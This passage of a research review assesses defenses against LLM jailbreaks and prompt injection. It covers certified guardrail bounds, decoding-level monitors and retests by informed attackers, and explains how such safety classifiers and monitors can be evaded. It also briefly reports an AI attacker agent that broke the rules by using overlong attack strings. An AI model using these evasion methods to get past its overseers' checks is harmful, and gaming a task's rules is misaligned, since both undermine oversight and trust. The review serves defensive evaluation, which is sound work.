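where δ is the chance of error that the operator will accept. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 2 percent and δ at 5 percent, this gives 3.9 percent. The second limit, based on the binomial distribution, gives 3.8 percent, so that is the bound. An operator can also choose a maximum risk and use the same method to find settings that meet it, with a correction for testing many settings at once.

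The proof by Kang and colleagues limits only the average risk, although the theorem as written seems to limit the risk of each answer. Some prompts could therefore always succeed even when the average is low. For example, if 1 percent of the calibration prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest carry a risk of 1 percent, the average risk is about 2 percent.

| Share of prompts that always succeed | Average risk | Within the 3.8% bound? |
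|---|---|---|
| 1% (calibration set) | 2% | Yes |
| 3% | 4% | No |
| 10% | 11% | No |
| 100% (the attacker) | 100% | No |

The mathematics is correct in every row, but the bound applies only to the first row because the other rows use a different mix of prompts. An attacker can also use a kind of prompt that was not in the calibration set.

In this example the guardrail detects the harmful answers, so an operator who recalculated the average during an attack would see it rise. If a prompt makes the guardrail miss harmful answers, the measured risk stays low. The bound could still hold for the guardrail's scores while users receive harmful answers.

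Kang and colleagues tested their defense against attacks by adding GCG strings to requests from two public benchmarks. The average risk stayed below the bound, and every setting they had certified for a maximum risk of 10 percent stayed below that level. But they optimized the strings on the underlying language model, not on the full system with its guardrail and rollback, so these are transfer attacks. The results show that the bound holds when the test prompts resemble the calibration prompts, as the theory predicts. Their decoder also had a lower risk than SafeDecoding and the other methods they compared it with, but the comparison favors their decoder because it rewrites text until the guardrail approves, and the same guardrail's score is the measure of risk.

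They acknowledge both problems in an appendix: the certificate depends on the quality of the classifier, and new kinds of user requests or attacks "may compromise safety". They suggest that future versions could update the certificate while the system is in use. That would help with gradual changes in what users ask, but an attacker who needs only one answer could succeed before the update.

### Safe according to whom, and over which inputs?

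Two questions show what a certificate covers: who or what decides that an answer is safe, and which inputs the proof includes.

| Method | Safe according to | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | The label of the unaltered picture | Every picture within the radius |
| Erasing and checking | A filter that reads the plain request | Any suffix up to a set length |
| SmoothLLM | A judge that reads the answers | Suffixes that fail after *k* changes |
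| InferenceGuard | A learned cost model | Any prompt with a safe answer, given a perfect search |
| C-SafeGen | A guardrail model | Prompts like the calibration set, on average |

Only the first two methods offer a guarantee against an attacker who chooses the worst input from a clearly defined set, and neither guarantee covers a jailbreak that rewords the request. Value-filtered decoding also has a proof, but its limit on unnecessary changes assumes that no attacker chooses the prompts.

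The same questions can help a tester decide what to attack. For InferenceGuard and C-SafeGen, the obvious target is the scoring model. The test then needs a separate judge, because the scoring model would rate a successful attack as safe. For SmoothLLM, a tester would optimize a string over many randomly altered copies at once, to see how large *k* can get.

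## What recent papers on decoding-level defenses report

Of 11 papers that propose decoding-level defenses, one reports an attack designed specifically to beat its own defense. In that paper, on backtracking, Zhang and colleagues found that their tailored attack did worse than a generic one. In a second paper, the researchers searched repeatedly for inputs that got past the defended system. Six papers report tests with existing attacks, with no sign that anyone changed them for the defense, and three report tests on fixed sets of benchmark prompts.

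The 11 papers aren't a random sample, so 1 in 11 can't be taken as the rate for the whole field. Five describe defenses from earlier sections, chosen to cover different approaches: Safe Beam Search, SafeDecoding, backtracking, TrajGuard and InferenceGuard. The other six, all from 2026, came from a search for recent work. Including SecDecoding, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, C-SafeGen and the red flag token would have added four more papers with no attack designed for the defense.

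### How the six newer defenses work

Three of the six stop an answer when it looks dangerous. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, present SEAT, which writes four candidate answers in parallel. At each step, a separate reward model gives every likely next token a safety score between 0 and 1. The risk of the step is

*U* = Σ *p*(*v*) × (1 − *s*(*v*)),

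where *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v* and *s*(*v*) is the token's safety score. SEAT keeps a running risk for each candidate, smoothed with the same weights as TrajGuard's. On average, the step risk was 0.72 for harmful prompts and 0.43 for harmless ones. If every step had exactly these values, the running risk of a harmful answer would go .14, .26, .35, .43, .48. At the fifth token it would pass .43, the most that the harmless answer could ever reach. This smoothing delays detection slightly, but it prevents a single word like "kill" from blocking a question about Linux processes. SEAT converts the running risk into a safety score and refuses if all four candidates score below 0.75. Otherwise it returns the safest one.

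*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeProbing, which checks the unfinished answer at a random 20 percent of tokens. At each check, it temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" and uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to measure how likely "illegal and unethical" is to follow. If the average loss on "illegal and unethical" is below 2, a typical probability of about 14 percent or more per token, the system stops and refuses.

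In one of the paper's examples, the loss was 4.4 in the introduction to a harmful answer, below 0.3 during the instructions, and 5.3 in the closing remarks about prevention, so a check at the end would have missed the danger. On Qwen2.5-7B, checking only finished answers blocked 29 percent of prompts from an attack called AutoDAN-Turbo, while checking at 5 percent of tokens blocked 93 percent. The difference was smaller on Mistral-7B, at 87 and 99 percent, but these results are still some of the best evidence for acting before an answer is complete.

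In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to predict from the first few tokens whether the whole answer will be unsafe. Their monitor reads the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each position, not just the token the model picked. To train it, they sampled 16 continuations from the same starting point and recorded the share that a judge called unsafe. Value-filtered decoding estimates the same quantity but counts safe answers instead. Sixteen samples give a coarse estimate. If 5 percent of continuations are unsafe, all 16 will be safe 44 percent of the time, yet an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of at least one unsafe answer. Training on many examples should average out some of this noise.

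In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) extend SafeDecoding's idea to models with different vocabularies. They wanted to restore refusals in models that had lost them through fine-tuning for fields like medicine or finance. Their system translates a small safe model's likely next tokens into the fine-tuned model's vocabulary and averages the two models' probabilities, usually for the first six tokens. It then completes three candidate answers, and a judge picks the safest.

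Plain averaging changes the probabilities less than SafeDecoding's formula does. With the probabilities from the earlier SafeDecoding example, the average still puts *Sure* ahead of *I*, .45 to .375. A refusal that begins with *I* remains possible only because AlignBeam also keeps the next two candidates.

The last two defenses change the model's activations, which affects token choice indirectly. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. If attention is more spread out than it was at the end of the prompt, an alarm signal *C* rises from near 0 toward 1. TERM then multiplies one layer's change to the activations by 1 − 9*C*, with a minimum of −1. A signal of .05 roughly halves the change, .11 cancels it, and anything above .22 reverses it completely. *CounterSteer* (2026) also changes activations, but defends against prompt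 injection, where the text a model reads contains hidden instructions.

### Eleven defenses and their tests

The third column shows whether the attackers searched for prompts against the defended system or sent prompts they already had. "Apparently not" means the description of the attacks suggests they didn't search but doesn't confirm it.

| Defense | Test | Search against the defended system? | Attack designed for it? | Main result |
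|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Beam Search | Plain harmful requests, after training on math | No | No | ASR about 8% |
| SafeDecoding | Existing attacks and templates, stored prompts | Apparently not | No | ASR 0–4% on Vicuna |
| Backtracking | Three existing attacks and a tailored one, with up to an hour of computing per request | Yes | Yes | ASR 3–37% on Llama, 12–60% on Gemma |
| TrajGuard | Twelve existing attacks | Apparently not | No | ASR about 5% on average |
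| InferenceGuard | Ordinary prompts from a safety dataset | No | No | 0–6% of answers over the safety budget |
| SEAT | Four existing attacks, at SafeDecoding's settings | Apparently not | No | ASR 0–8% on two main models |
| SafeProbing | Seven existing attacks, 520 prompts each | No | No | ASR 2% on Mistral, 5% on Qwen |
| TERM | Seven existing attacks, 650 prompts in all | No | No | ASR 2–11% on three main models |
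| ProbGuard | Six existing attacks on 200 harmful requests | Apparently not | No | ASR at most 1% |
| AlignBeam | Five fixed benchmarks, up to 1,315 prompts each | No | No | 8.5% of plain requests and 79% of jailbreaks not refused |
| CounterSteer | Repeated search on 18 cases | Yes | The same search for every defense | 13 of 18 cases broken |

The two defenses tested against a search have the highest reported attack success rates, apart from AlignBeam's result on jailbreaks. They are not necessarily the weakest defenses, because the models, requests and judges all differ, and a search finds failures that stored prompts miss.

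### Prompts written for another model

PAIR depends on feedback from the model it attacks. Zhao and colleagues ran it on Vicuna, because Vicuna is easier to break and needs fewer rounds, and then sent the finished prompts to Qwen and Mistral. The attack therefore got no feedback from either model, with or without SafeProbing. Its prompts still succeeded 51 percent of the time on undefended Qwen, and 9 percent of the time with SafeProbing. That is a real improvement against prompts developed on another model, but the test doesn't show how well SafeProbing would stop prompts that PAIR had refined against it.

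Dang and colleagues used the same prompts against every defense on a given model so that differences in the results would come from the defenses. This is a fair comparison, but it means nobody adapted a prompt to any of the defenses. Tan and colleagues used SafeDecoding's attack settings, and their figures for SafeDecoding on Vicuna match the original paper's on all four attacks, so they may have reused its published prompts too.

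The choice of prompts and models can greatly change how effective a defense appears. Tan and colleagues report an ASR between 0 and 4 percent for SafeDecoding on Vicuna and Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 67 percent on Qwen, compared with 69 percent with no defense. Both results could be correct, because Zhao and colleagues used mostly different attacks and had to train SafeDecoding's refusing copy of Qwen themselves, which may have hurt SafeDecoding's performance. A reader who saw only Tan and colleagues' table would think that SafeDecoding stops nearly all attacks but causes many false refusals.

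Tan and colleagues also retested Root Defense, a 2025 method that corrects unsafe text as the model generates it. The GCG and PAIR attacks succeeded against it 28 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 8 percent against SEAT. These attacks weren't tailored to Root Defense either, so an attacker who knew the defense could presumably do at least as well.

### Counting plain requests as attacks

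Many of these papers use AdvBench, a set of 520 blunt harmful requests that contain no jailbreak. Chawla and colleagues count it among their "adversarial benchmarks" and report that AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate on it from 38.1 to 91.5 percent. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the average rose by only 1.5 points, to 21.0 percent, and the finance model's refusal rate fell by 9.5 points.

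These rates come from matching refusal phrases, so some answers not counted as refusals may have been harmless. When the benchmark's own judge scored the answers, 97.2 percent were safe on AdvBench but only 31.4 percent on WildJailbreak. AlignBeam achieves its main purpose of restoring refusals that fine-tuning had removed, but it does very little against disguised requests.

A good score on plain requests is also weak evidence that a defense works when the model already has safety training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, undefended Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 99.6 percent of the plain requests in AdvBench but to only 31 percent of jailbreak prompts. Safe Beam Search and InferenceGuard have no results on jailbreaks. Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with four other decoding methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. That comparison measures how well each method steers ordinary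 answers, and including stronger methods doesn't make the prompts harder.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In these papers, "adaptive" often means only that an attack improves its prompts automatically. Tan and colleagues write that jailbreak research has moved toward "adaptive optimization-based methods", such as GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. Their defense, SEAT, has been tested against adaptive attacks in this sense. Their ethics section uses the word differently when it acknowledges that adaptive attackers may find ways to exploit SEAT's fixed thresholds and decoding rules. SEAT has not been tested against attackers who try to do this.

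The second sense is the one that matters for judging a defense. If GCG runs on the undefended model, its search uses no information about SEAT's reward model or threshold. Tan and colleagues say in their introduction that defenses need to withstand adaptive jailbreak attempts, so a reader could easily take their results as evidence that SEAT withstands them.

Dang and colleagues say in their conclusion that they leave adaptive attacks and multi-turn conversations to future work. In their limitations section, Zhao and colleagues discuss only what the system should show the user after it detects harm.

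### How close SEAT is to failing

Tan and colleagues varied SEAT's refusal threshold, which gives some idea of what an informed attacker would need to achieve. The table shows their results on Vicuna. The false refusal rates are ranges because the paper reports two figures for each threshold.

| Threshold | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 25–28% |
| 0.75 (default) | 2% | 0% | 3–9% |
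| 0.70 | 16% | 18% | 2–7% |
| 0.65 | 46% | 52% | 0–3% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 76% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold by 0.10 has the same effect as raising every answer's safety score by 0.10. If an attacker could find prompts that raised scores this much while the model kept complying, GCG's success rate would go from 2 to 46 percent. The operator couldn't easily respond by raising the threshold, because at 0.80 SEAT already refuses about a quarter of the harmless test questions. Nobody has shown how hard it is to raise the score by that much, but the stored prompts were not designed to raise it, and many of them fell short of the threshold by less than 0.10.

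Tan and colleagues chose the threshold on the same attacks that appear in their main results, which could also make SEAT look better than it is. They partly addressed this by testing the default threshold on new data, where it gave an ASR of 5 percent on ReNeLLM and a false refusal rate of 4 percent on a new set of harmless questions. So the setting carries over to at least one other generic attack.

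In another experiment relevant to Safe Beam Search, they removed the smoothing and the part of the score that measures absolute risk, leaving a decoder that keeps the safest candidate relative to the others and never refuses. The ASR rose to between 64 and 82 percent. Safe Beam Search also ranks candidates only against each other, so the result supports the suspicion that it would fail when every candidate is harmful. The two decoders differ in other ways, so a direct test would be better.

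SEAT's reward model is a fine-tuned relative of Llama Guard, and Tan and colleagues used a Llama Guard model to decide which attacks had succeeded, so the two models could make the same mistakes. A second judge from a different family gave the answers average harm scores of 1.0 to 1.6 out of 5, so the low ASR on these prompts is unlikely to be an error. The comparison of false refusals is less reliable. Tan and colleagues report that SafeDecoding refused 82 percent of XSTest's harmless questions on Llama 2, but they identified refusals by looking for refusal phrases, a method that greatly overstated SafeDecoding's refusals in Wang, Zhu and Cheng's tests.

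Tan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on SEAT's ASR. The proof assumes that harmful answers have a higher expected risk than harmless ones at every step, which is exactly what an informed attacker would try to change. The limit doesn't apply at the paper's own settings either. It requires a risk threshold of

θ = *m* + √(2 ln(*N*/α) / *n*),

where *m* is the expected risk of harmless text, *N* is the number of steps checked, α is the acceptable rate of false refusals, and *n* measures how much the smoothing helps. With *m* at 0.43, α at 5 percent and *n* at 9, the most that SEAT's smoothing allows, θ is about 1.25 even for a single step. Risk can't exceed 1, so a system with this threshold would never refuse anything.

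### Failures behind the averages

The other defenses also performed worse on some models than in their main results. TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 38 to 97 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 67 to 68 percent on Qwen3-8B. SafeProbing blocked 95 and 98 percent of attacks on its two main models. On three others, it blocked only 61 to 75 percent of prompts from DRA, an attack that disguises a request and gets the model to reconstruct it.

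TERM can also make a model more vulnerable to some prompts. On Qwen3-14B, it blocked about 103 of 650 attack prompts that had worked before, but about 56 that had failed now succeeded. Dang and colleagues usefully counted these cases, since the average shows only the net improvement. Many evaluations use only prompts that beat the undefended model, so they would have missed all 56. An attacker who can query the defended service has no reason to try only those prompts.

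ProbGuard has the lowest ASR in the table. If one attack in 100 gets through, the true rate for similar prompts could be as high as about 5 percent because of sampling error. A bigger uncertainty is how ProbGuard handles answers that start out harmless. Its result is based on the first ten tokens, whereas Llama-2-7B took much longer to show signs of a jailbreak in the TrajGuard experiments. ProbGuard uses probabilities and the prompt instead of activations, so it may detect a jailbreak sooner. To test it against attackers who know the defense, researchers would need to look for prompts whose answers appear safe for the first ten tokens but become harmful later.

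### A comparison with errors in its code

A test of several defenses on the same models and attacks would be more useful than separate papers with different settings. Mitra (2026) attempted one in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, using seven models and five types of attack. The paper originally reported that one steering defense stopped most of the attacks but often failed against prefilling. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results, including this one, unsupported. The original figures are therefore not evidence for or against any of the defenses.

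According to the note, the paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. If a defense intervenes only when a model's activations at some layer look different from those for harmless text, it can't detect an attack that keeps those activations looking harmless, even if it checks at every token. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show how hard such an attack would be to find, but it does give testers a type of attack to try against any defense of this kind.

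### What a repeated search found

Of the six newer papers, only *CounterSteer* reports results from a search against the defended system. The researchers tested 18 cases, running the same search against several defenses and counting a case as broken if any attempt succeeded.

| Defense | Success per attempt | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier inference-time defenses | 60% and 60% | 18 and 17 of 18 |
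| CounterSteer | 30% | 13 of 18 |
| SecAlign | 0.2% | 1 of 18 |

Without a defense, 71 percent of attempts succeeded, and CounterSteer cut that rate by more than half. But an attacker needs only one successful attempt, and at least one attempt succeeded against CounterSteer in 72 percent of the 18 cases. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten. The result also depends heavily on what counts as obeying an injected instruction. On a stricter count that required an exact match, the search succeeded in only 1 of the 18 cases.

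SecAlign did far better, but it changes the model's weights through training, which costs more to deploy. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that the search used kinds of wording that were also in SecAlign's training data. The result therefore shows that training can protect against familiar types of injection, but not how well it would work against new ones.

The researchers ran the same search on every defense, so it wasn't tailored to CounterSteer's use of steering. An attacker who tailored the search might break more than 13 cases. Even this general search showed that two published defenses protected almost none of the cases, although both had lowered the success rate per attempt.

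## What happened when informed attackers retested published defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defenses. They published the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

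### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The defenses fall into four groups. Some add protective text to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter text with a separate classifier, and some rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. Ten of the twelve address prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside text, such as an email). Only RPO and circuit breakers address jailbreaks.

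All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, sees how well it does, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

- **Gradient attack.** This was GCG, which they ran only on RPO because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training wrote the attacks and learned from its scores. It had read the method section of the paper describing the defense.
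- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. Against filters, it also saw the filter's confidence score.
- **People.** More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work, then checked the successes by hand in case an attack had only exploited flaws in the scoring. The search results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which used Llama 3.3 70B.

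| Defense | What it does | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful internal states | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
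| MetaSecAlign | Similar training, using preferred and rejected answers | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a classifier | Search | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

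PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it on, Gemini completed 39 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent. A filter will stop some attacks just by interrupting that many tasks.

The results for GPT-5 Mini illustrate what fixed tests miss. A standard injection template never worked on this model, even with no defense, so a useless defense would have scored perfectly on that test. The search succeeded 75 percent of the time without a defense. Spotlighting reduced this to 47 percent and PIGuard to 49 percent, so some of the defenses may have helped. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would overcome them, but they didn't test this.

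They also deliberately left out one family of defenses. In systems such as CaMeL, the assistant plans its actions before it reads any outside text, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. The attack would have been certain to fail against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. They suit fewer tasks, but they are an important exception to the idea that a determined attacker can break every defense.

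### What knowledge of the defense adds

Tests of MELON provide a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains by knowing the defense. MELON runs the assistant once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the outside text rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

| Attack on Llama 3.3 70B with MELON | ASR |
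|---|---|
| Fixed template | 23% |
| Search, without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Search, with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

The first search found, by chance, injections that worked only in the normal run. With the paper and code, the attacker quickly found a way to produce such injections deliberately. With this knowledge, the share of failed cases fell from 24 to 5 percent, but the larger gain, 53 points, came from searching against the defended system. The proportions may differ elsewhere, since this is one defense on one model, but the result suggests that a team that doesn't know how to tailor an attack can still learn a lot by running a strong general search on its complete system.

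### People against the search

The automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time in the 29 scenarios that it and the contest both covered, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. This result compares many people with a single run of a program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

The organizers didn't tell participants that a defense might be present, so the participants were less informed than the automated attackers. But they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt. On one version of Gemini, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. If each submission has a 0.4 percent chance, though, 250 independent submissions have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and a contest with hundreds of people can easily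 produce that many submissions.

### Do the results carry over to decoding-level defenses?

None of the twelve defenses filters beams or reweights tokens. The most similar is circuit breakers, which act on the model's internal states as it generates text. Their designers had reported average attack success rates below 10 percent, but an attack using reinforcement learning found prompts that got harmful answers every time. Unlike the embedding attack by Schwinn and Geisler ("Stopping or undoing an answer midway"), this one used prompts made of real text. It still needed access beyond a chat window, because it used the model's token probabilities to compute its score.

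The methods should carry over easily. Reinforcement learning and search don't need gradients from the defended system, so a decoder can't stop them by making its gradients useless. They need only a way to send text and some measure of progress. An attacker who rebuilds a published defense around a public model can get that measure by reading the defense's risk scores directly.

There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. First, an injected instruction can look innocent, because moving a meeting or forwarding a file is harmless in the right context, and a filter that reads only the outside text may be unable to recognize it as an attack. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to end in a harmful answer, which a decoding-level defense can inspect. Second, a decoder that replaces every blocked answer with the same refusal gives a remote attacker little to learn from. Nasr and colleagues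 found that a bare yes or no made their search close to random guessing, so they added more detailed feedback.

*Revisiting JBShield* is more pessimistic. Like *DoubtProbe*, it argues that decoding-time defenses such as SafeDecoding depend on signals that a jailbreak can suppress, but it didn't attack any of these defenses. Most decoding-time defenses would probably do much worse against informed attackers than their papers report, but nobody has measured how much worse.

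### Two other retests of prompt-injection defenses

In May 2025, a few months before the twelve-defense study, Jia and colleagues retested several defenses, including StruQ and SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign. StruQ's designers had reported that GCG attacks succeeded 4 percent of the time, and SecAlign's had reported zero. But both teams had tested mainly with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues used many tasks, then adapted the attack to the markers that both defenses use to separate instructions from data.

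| Defense | Designers' GCG result | GCG, varied tasks | Adapted GCG, varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| SecAlign | 0% | 24% | 46% |

For StruQ, most of the increase in attack success came before anyone adapted the attack. The original tests had not even tried a reasonable range of attack goals. On a second set of tasks, unmodified GCG succeeded against SecAlign 72 percent of the time, and the adapted version 88 percent. Each test used only 25 to 50 cases, but the differences from the designers' figures are far too large to be due to chance.

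Adapting an attack didn't always help. A simpler, handwritten attack on SecAlign succeeded 6 percent of the time in its usual form and 4 percent after adaptation, perhaps because the adapted text was about twice as long.

Attention Tracker, a detector that monitors a model's attention, did worse. It had caught every ordinary attack in one set of tests. After Jia and colleagues included the detector's score in the attack's objective, it missed between 66 and 96 percent of attacks, depending on how much of the injected text the attacker could change. Another detector, PromptGuard, wrongly flagged 89 percent of clean texts in the same tests because its alarm threshold was poorly set, even though it scored 0.92 out of 1 on AUC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above clean text.

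The same month, Google DeepMind tested whether a hidden instruction could make its own Gemini models disclose a user's private information, such as a passport number (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The attacker had to write one text that would work in many conversations it had never seen. The team first optimized three kinds of attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 and replayed them against eight defenses. It then repeated the optimization with each defense switched on.

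The adaptive attack did at least as well as the transfer attack in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, even though it was developed against the defense. Shi and colleagues suspect that something like obfuscated gradients was the cause. A similar problem may explain why Zhang and colleagues' tailored attack on backtracking did worse than AutoDAN. Testers should therefore run transfer attacks as well as adaptive ones.

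The team trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts that had worked 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked 18 percent of the time on the new model. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself had more mixed results. One, called TAP, in which a language model repeatedly refines its attempts, succeeded 94.6 percent of the time when the hidden instruction was in a calendar entry and 53.6 percent when it was in an email. Another, which searches for strings of random tokens, almost never worked anymore. The 18 percent figure covers more scenarios than the calendar result, so part of the gap may come from the choice of scenario. Shi and colleagues nevertheless say that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the replayed prompts.

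A simple warning held up surprisingly well as a defense. Placed after the outside text, it told Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information and kept adaptive TAP's success rate to 10.8 percent in the calendar test. But the warning forbids the exact behavior the test measures, and the team expects it to generalize poorly to more complex attacks. It could also interfere when a user wants to share private information. Combining the warning with the retrained model lowered the rate to 6.2 percent. Such combined defenses are discussed in "Should a defense be judged by its strongest attacker?".

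### JBShield, broken and repaired

JBShield's designers tested their detector, which checks activations for two concepts, against an adapted version of GCG and reported an attack success rate of zero on Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* reports a better adaptation that reached 53.4 percent, and 64.1 percent after the researchers recalibrated the detector with a different number of examples.

These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate. Out of all 100 requests, the attack succeeded on 47 and 59. These successes came from changing the goal of an attack that the designers had already adapted once. A reader checking whether the original paper's attack took account of the defense's signal would have concluded that it did.

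The researchers then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations line up with the direction associated with refusal, at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt. It compares the resulting 15 numbers with those of ordinary harmless and plainly harmful prompts, and flags the prompt if they resemble neither. With its threshold set to flag about 5 percent of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield.

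They also attacked RTV, with full knowledge of its measurements and threshold. The better of two new attacks succeeded on 7 percent of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. To get past RTV, a prompt has to suppress refusal while leaving activations that look as if refusal had not been suppressed, and the search rarely found a prompt that did both.

This is a much better test than most defenses get, but a longer search might push the figure above 7 percent. The average attempt used 514 of the 600 steps allowed, so many ran out of steps. RTV also missed 42 percent of prompts from PAIR and 28 percent from AutoDAN, two attacks that had not been adapted to it. These are not success rates, because some of the missed prompts may fail to get a harmful answer. Still, an informed attacker would probably start with PAIR. All the results are for one model, Llama-3-8B.

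### A filter that leaked nothing

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a login token, in a chatbot's instructions. An attacking model tried to extract them, sending ten prompts per round and learning from the replies. Defenses that depended on the chatbot's obedience all broke within 277 rounds, as did a filter on incoming prompts, but one defense never failed. None had fully broken in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made the ones that later broke look much safer.

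The defense that held was an ordinary program that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times alongside the other defenses, and recorded no leaks across all 15,000 attacks.

Checking an answer for a known secret is much easier than judging whether it is harmful. The operator knows exactly which characters must not appear, so the program only has to compare strings, and no prompt can change how it compares them. Harmful answers can't be listed this way, because dangerous advice can take any wording and the same sentence may be harmless in one answer and dangerous in another. A defense against harm therefore needs some kind of judgment, usually from a trained model, and an attacker can look for that model's mistakes.

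The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. The program that counted leaks looked for matching strings, as the filter did, so it could hardly find a leak that the filter had missed. Both would have overlooked a reply that paraphrased the chatbot's instructions or gave a secret in code. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends, though that matters less than the scoring problem. Rescoring the stored replies with a different method would be more informative than another 15,000 attacks. The paper's simplest advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt, which is sound in any case because the model then can't reveal them.

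### Can AI agents do the testing?

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues had AI agents attack real image defenses and exercise versions with clean, simple code. The group of agents that broke 37 percent of the real defenses broke 87 percent of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises and 13 percent of the real defenses, while the later Claude Opus 4 broke 79 percent of the exercises and 30 percent of the real defenses. The hard part seems to be working with untidy research code, which the newer model handled much better. These scores date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

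Agents can also invent better general attacks. *Claudini* reports that agents with access to the target's weights developed an attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The attack got harmful requests past the classifier 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best existing method. Some decoding-level defenses rely on a similar classifier, but many of them apply it to the protected model's answer. An attacker would then have to make that model write text that misleads the classifier.

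Other attacks from the same project, which the agents had developed on unrelated models, succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign. The best earlier method succeeded 82 percent of the time. In the *CounterSteer* comparison, a repeated search had succeeded against SecAlign in only 1 of 18 cases, so that search was probably too weak to show how vulnerable this kind of training leaves a model.

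The agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning known methods. They also needed supervision. After one agent ran out of ideas, it began to cheat, for example by using longer attack strings than the rules allowed. Its apparent gains disappeared on new cases.

Attacks written in plain language succeed much more often when the attacker gets more tries. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, let AI attackers revise their approach over 15 rounds in 21 scenarios. They succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on the first attempt and between 8.3 and 19.0 percent of the time after 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a tester who uses a single model will miss many weaknesses.

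The strongest recent evidence comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). Sixteen agents worked in pairs on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and copying each other's best ideas, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. An attack succeeded if the target model took an action unrelated to the user's request. The table shows, for each target, the share of scenarios in which no attack succeeded.

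| Target | Weaker attackers, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70–82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73–77% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Attacks by the weaker attackers, three earlier Gemini models, exposed no weakness in Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries. The stronger attacker broke 13 percent of the scenarios with the same number of tries and 34 percent with the full budget. A robustness figure from an automated test therefore needs a date and the name of the attacking model, because a better attacker may soon make the figure obsolete.

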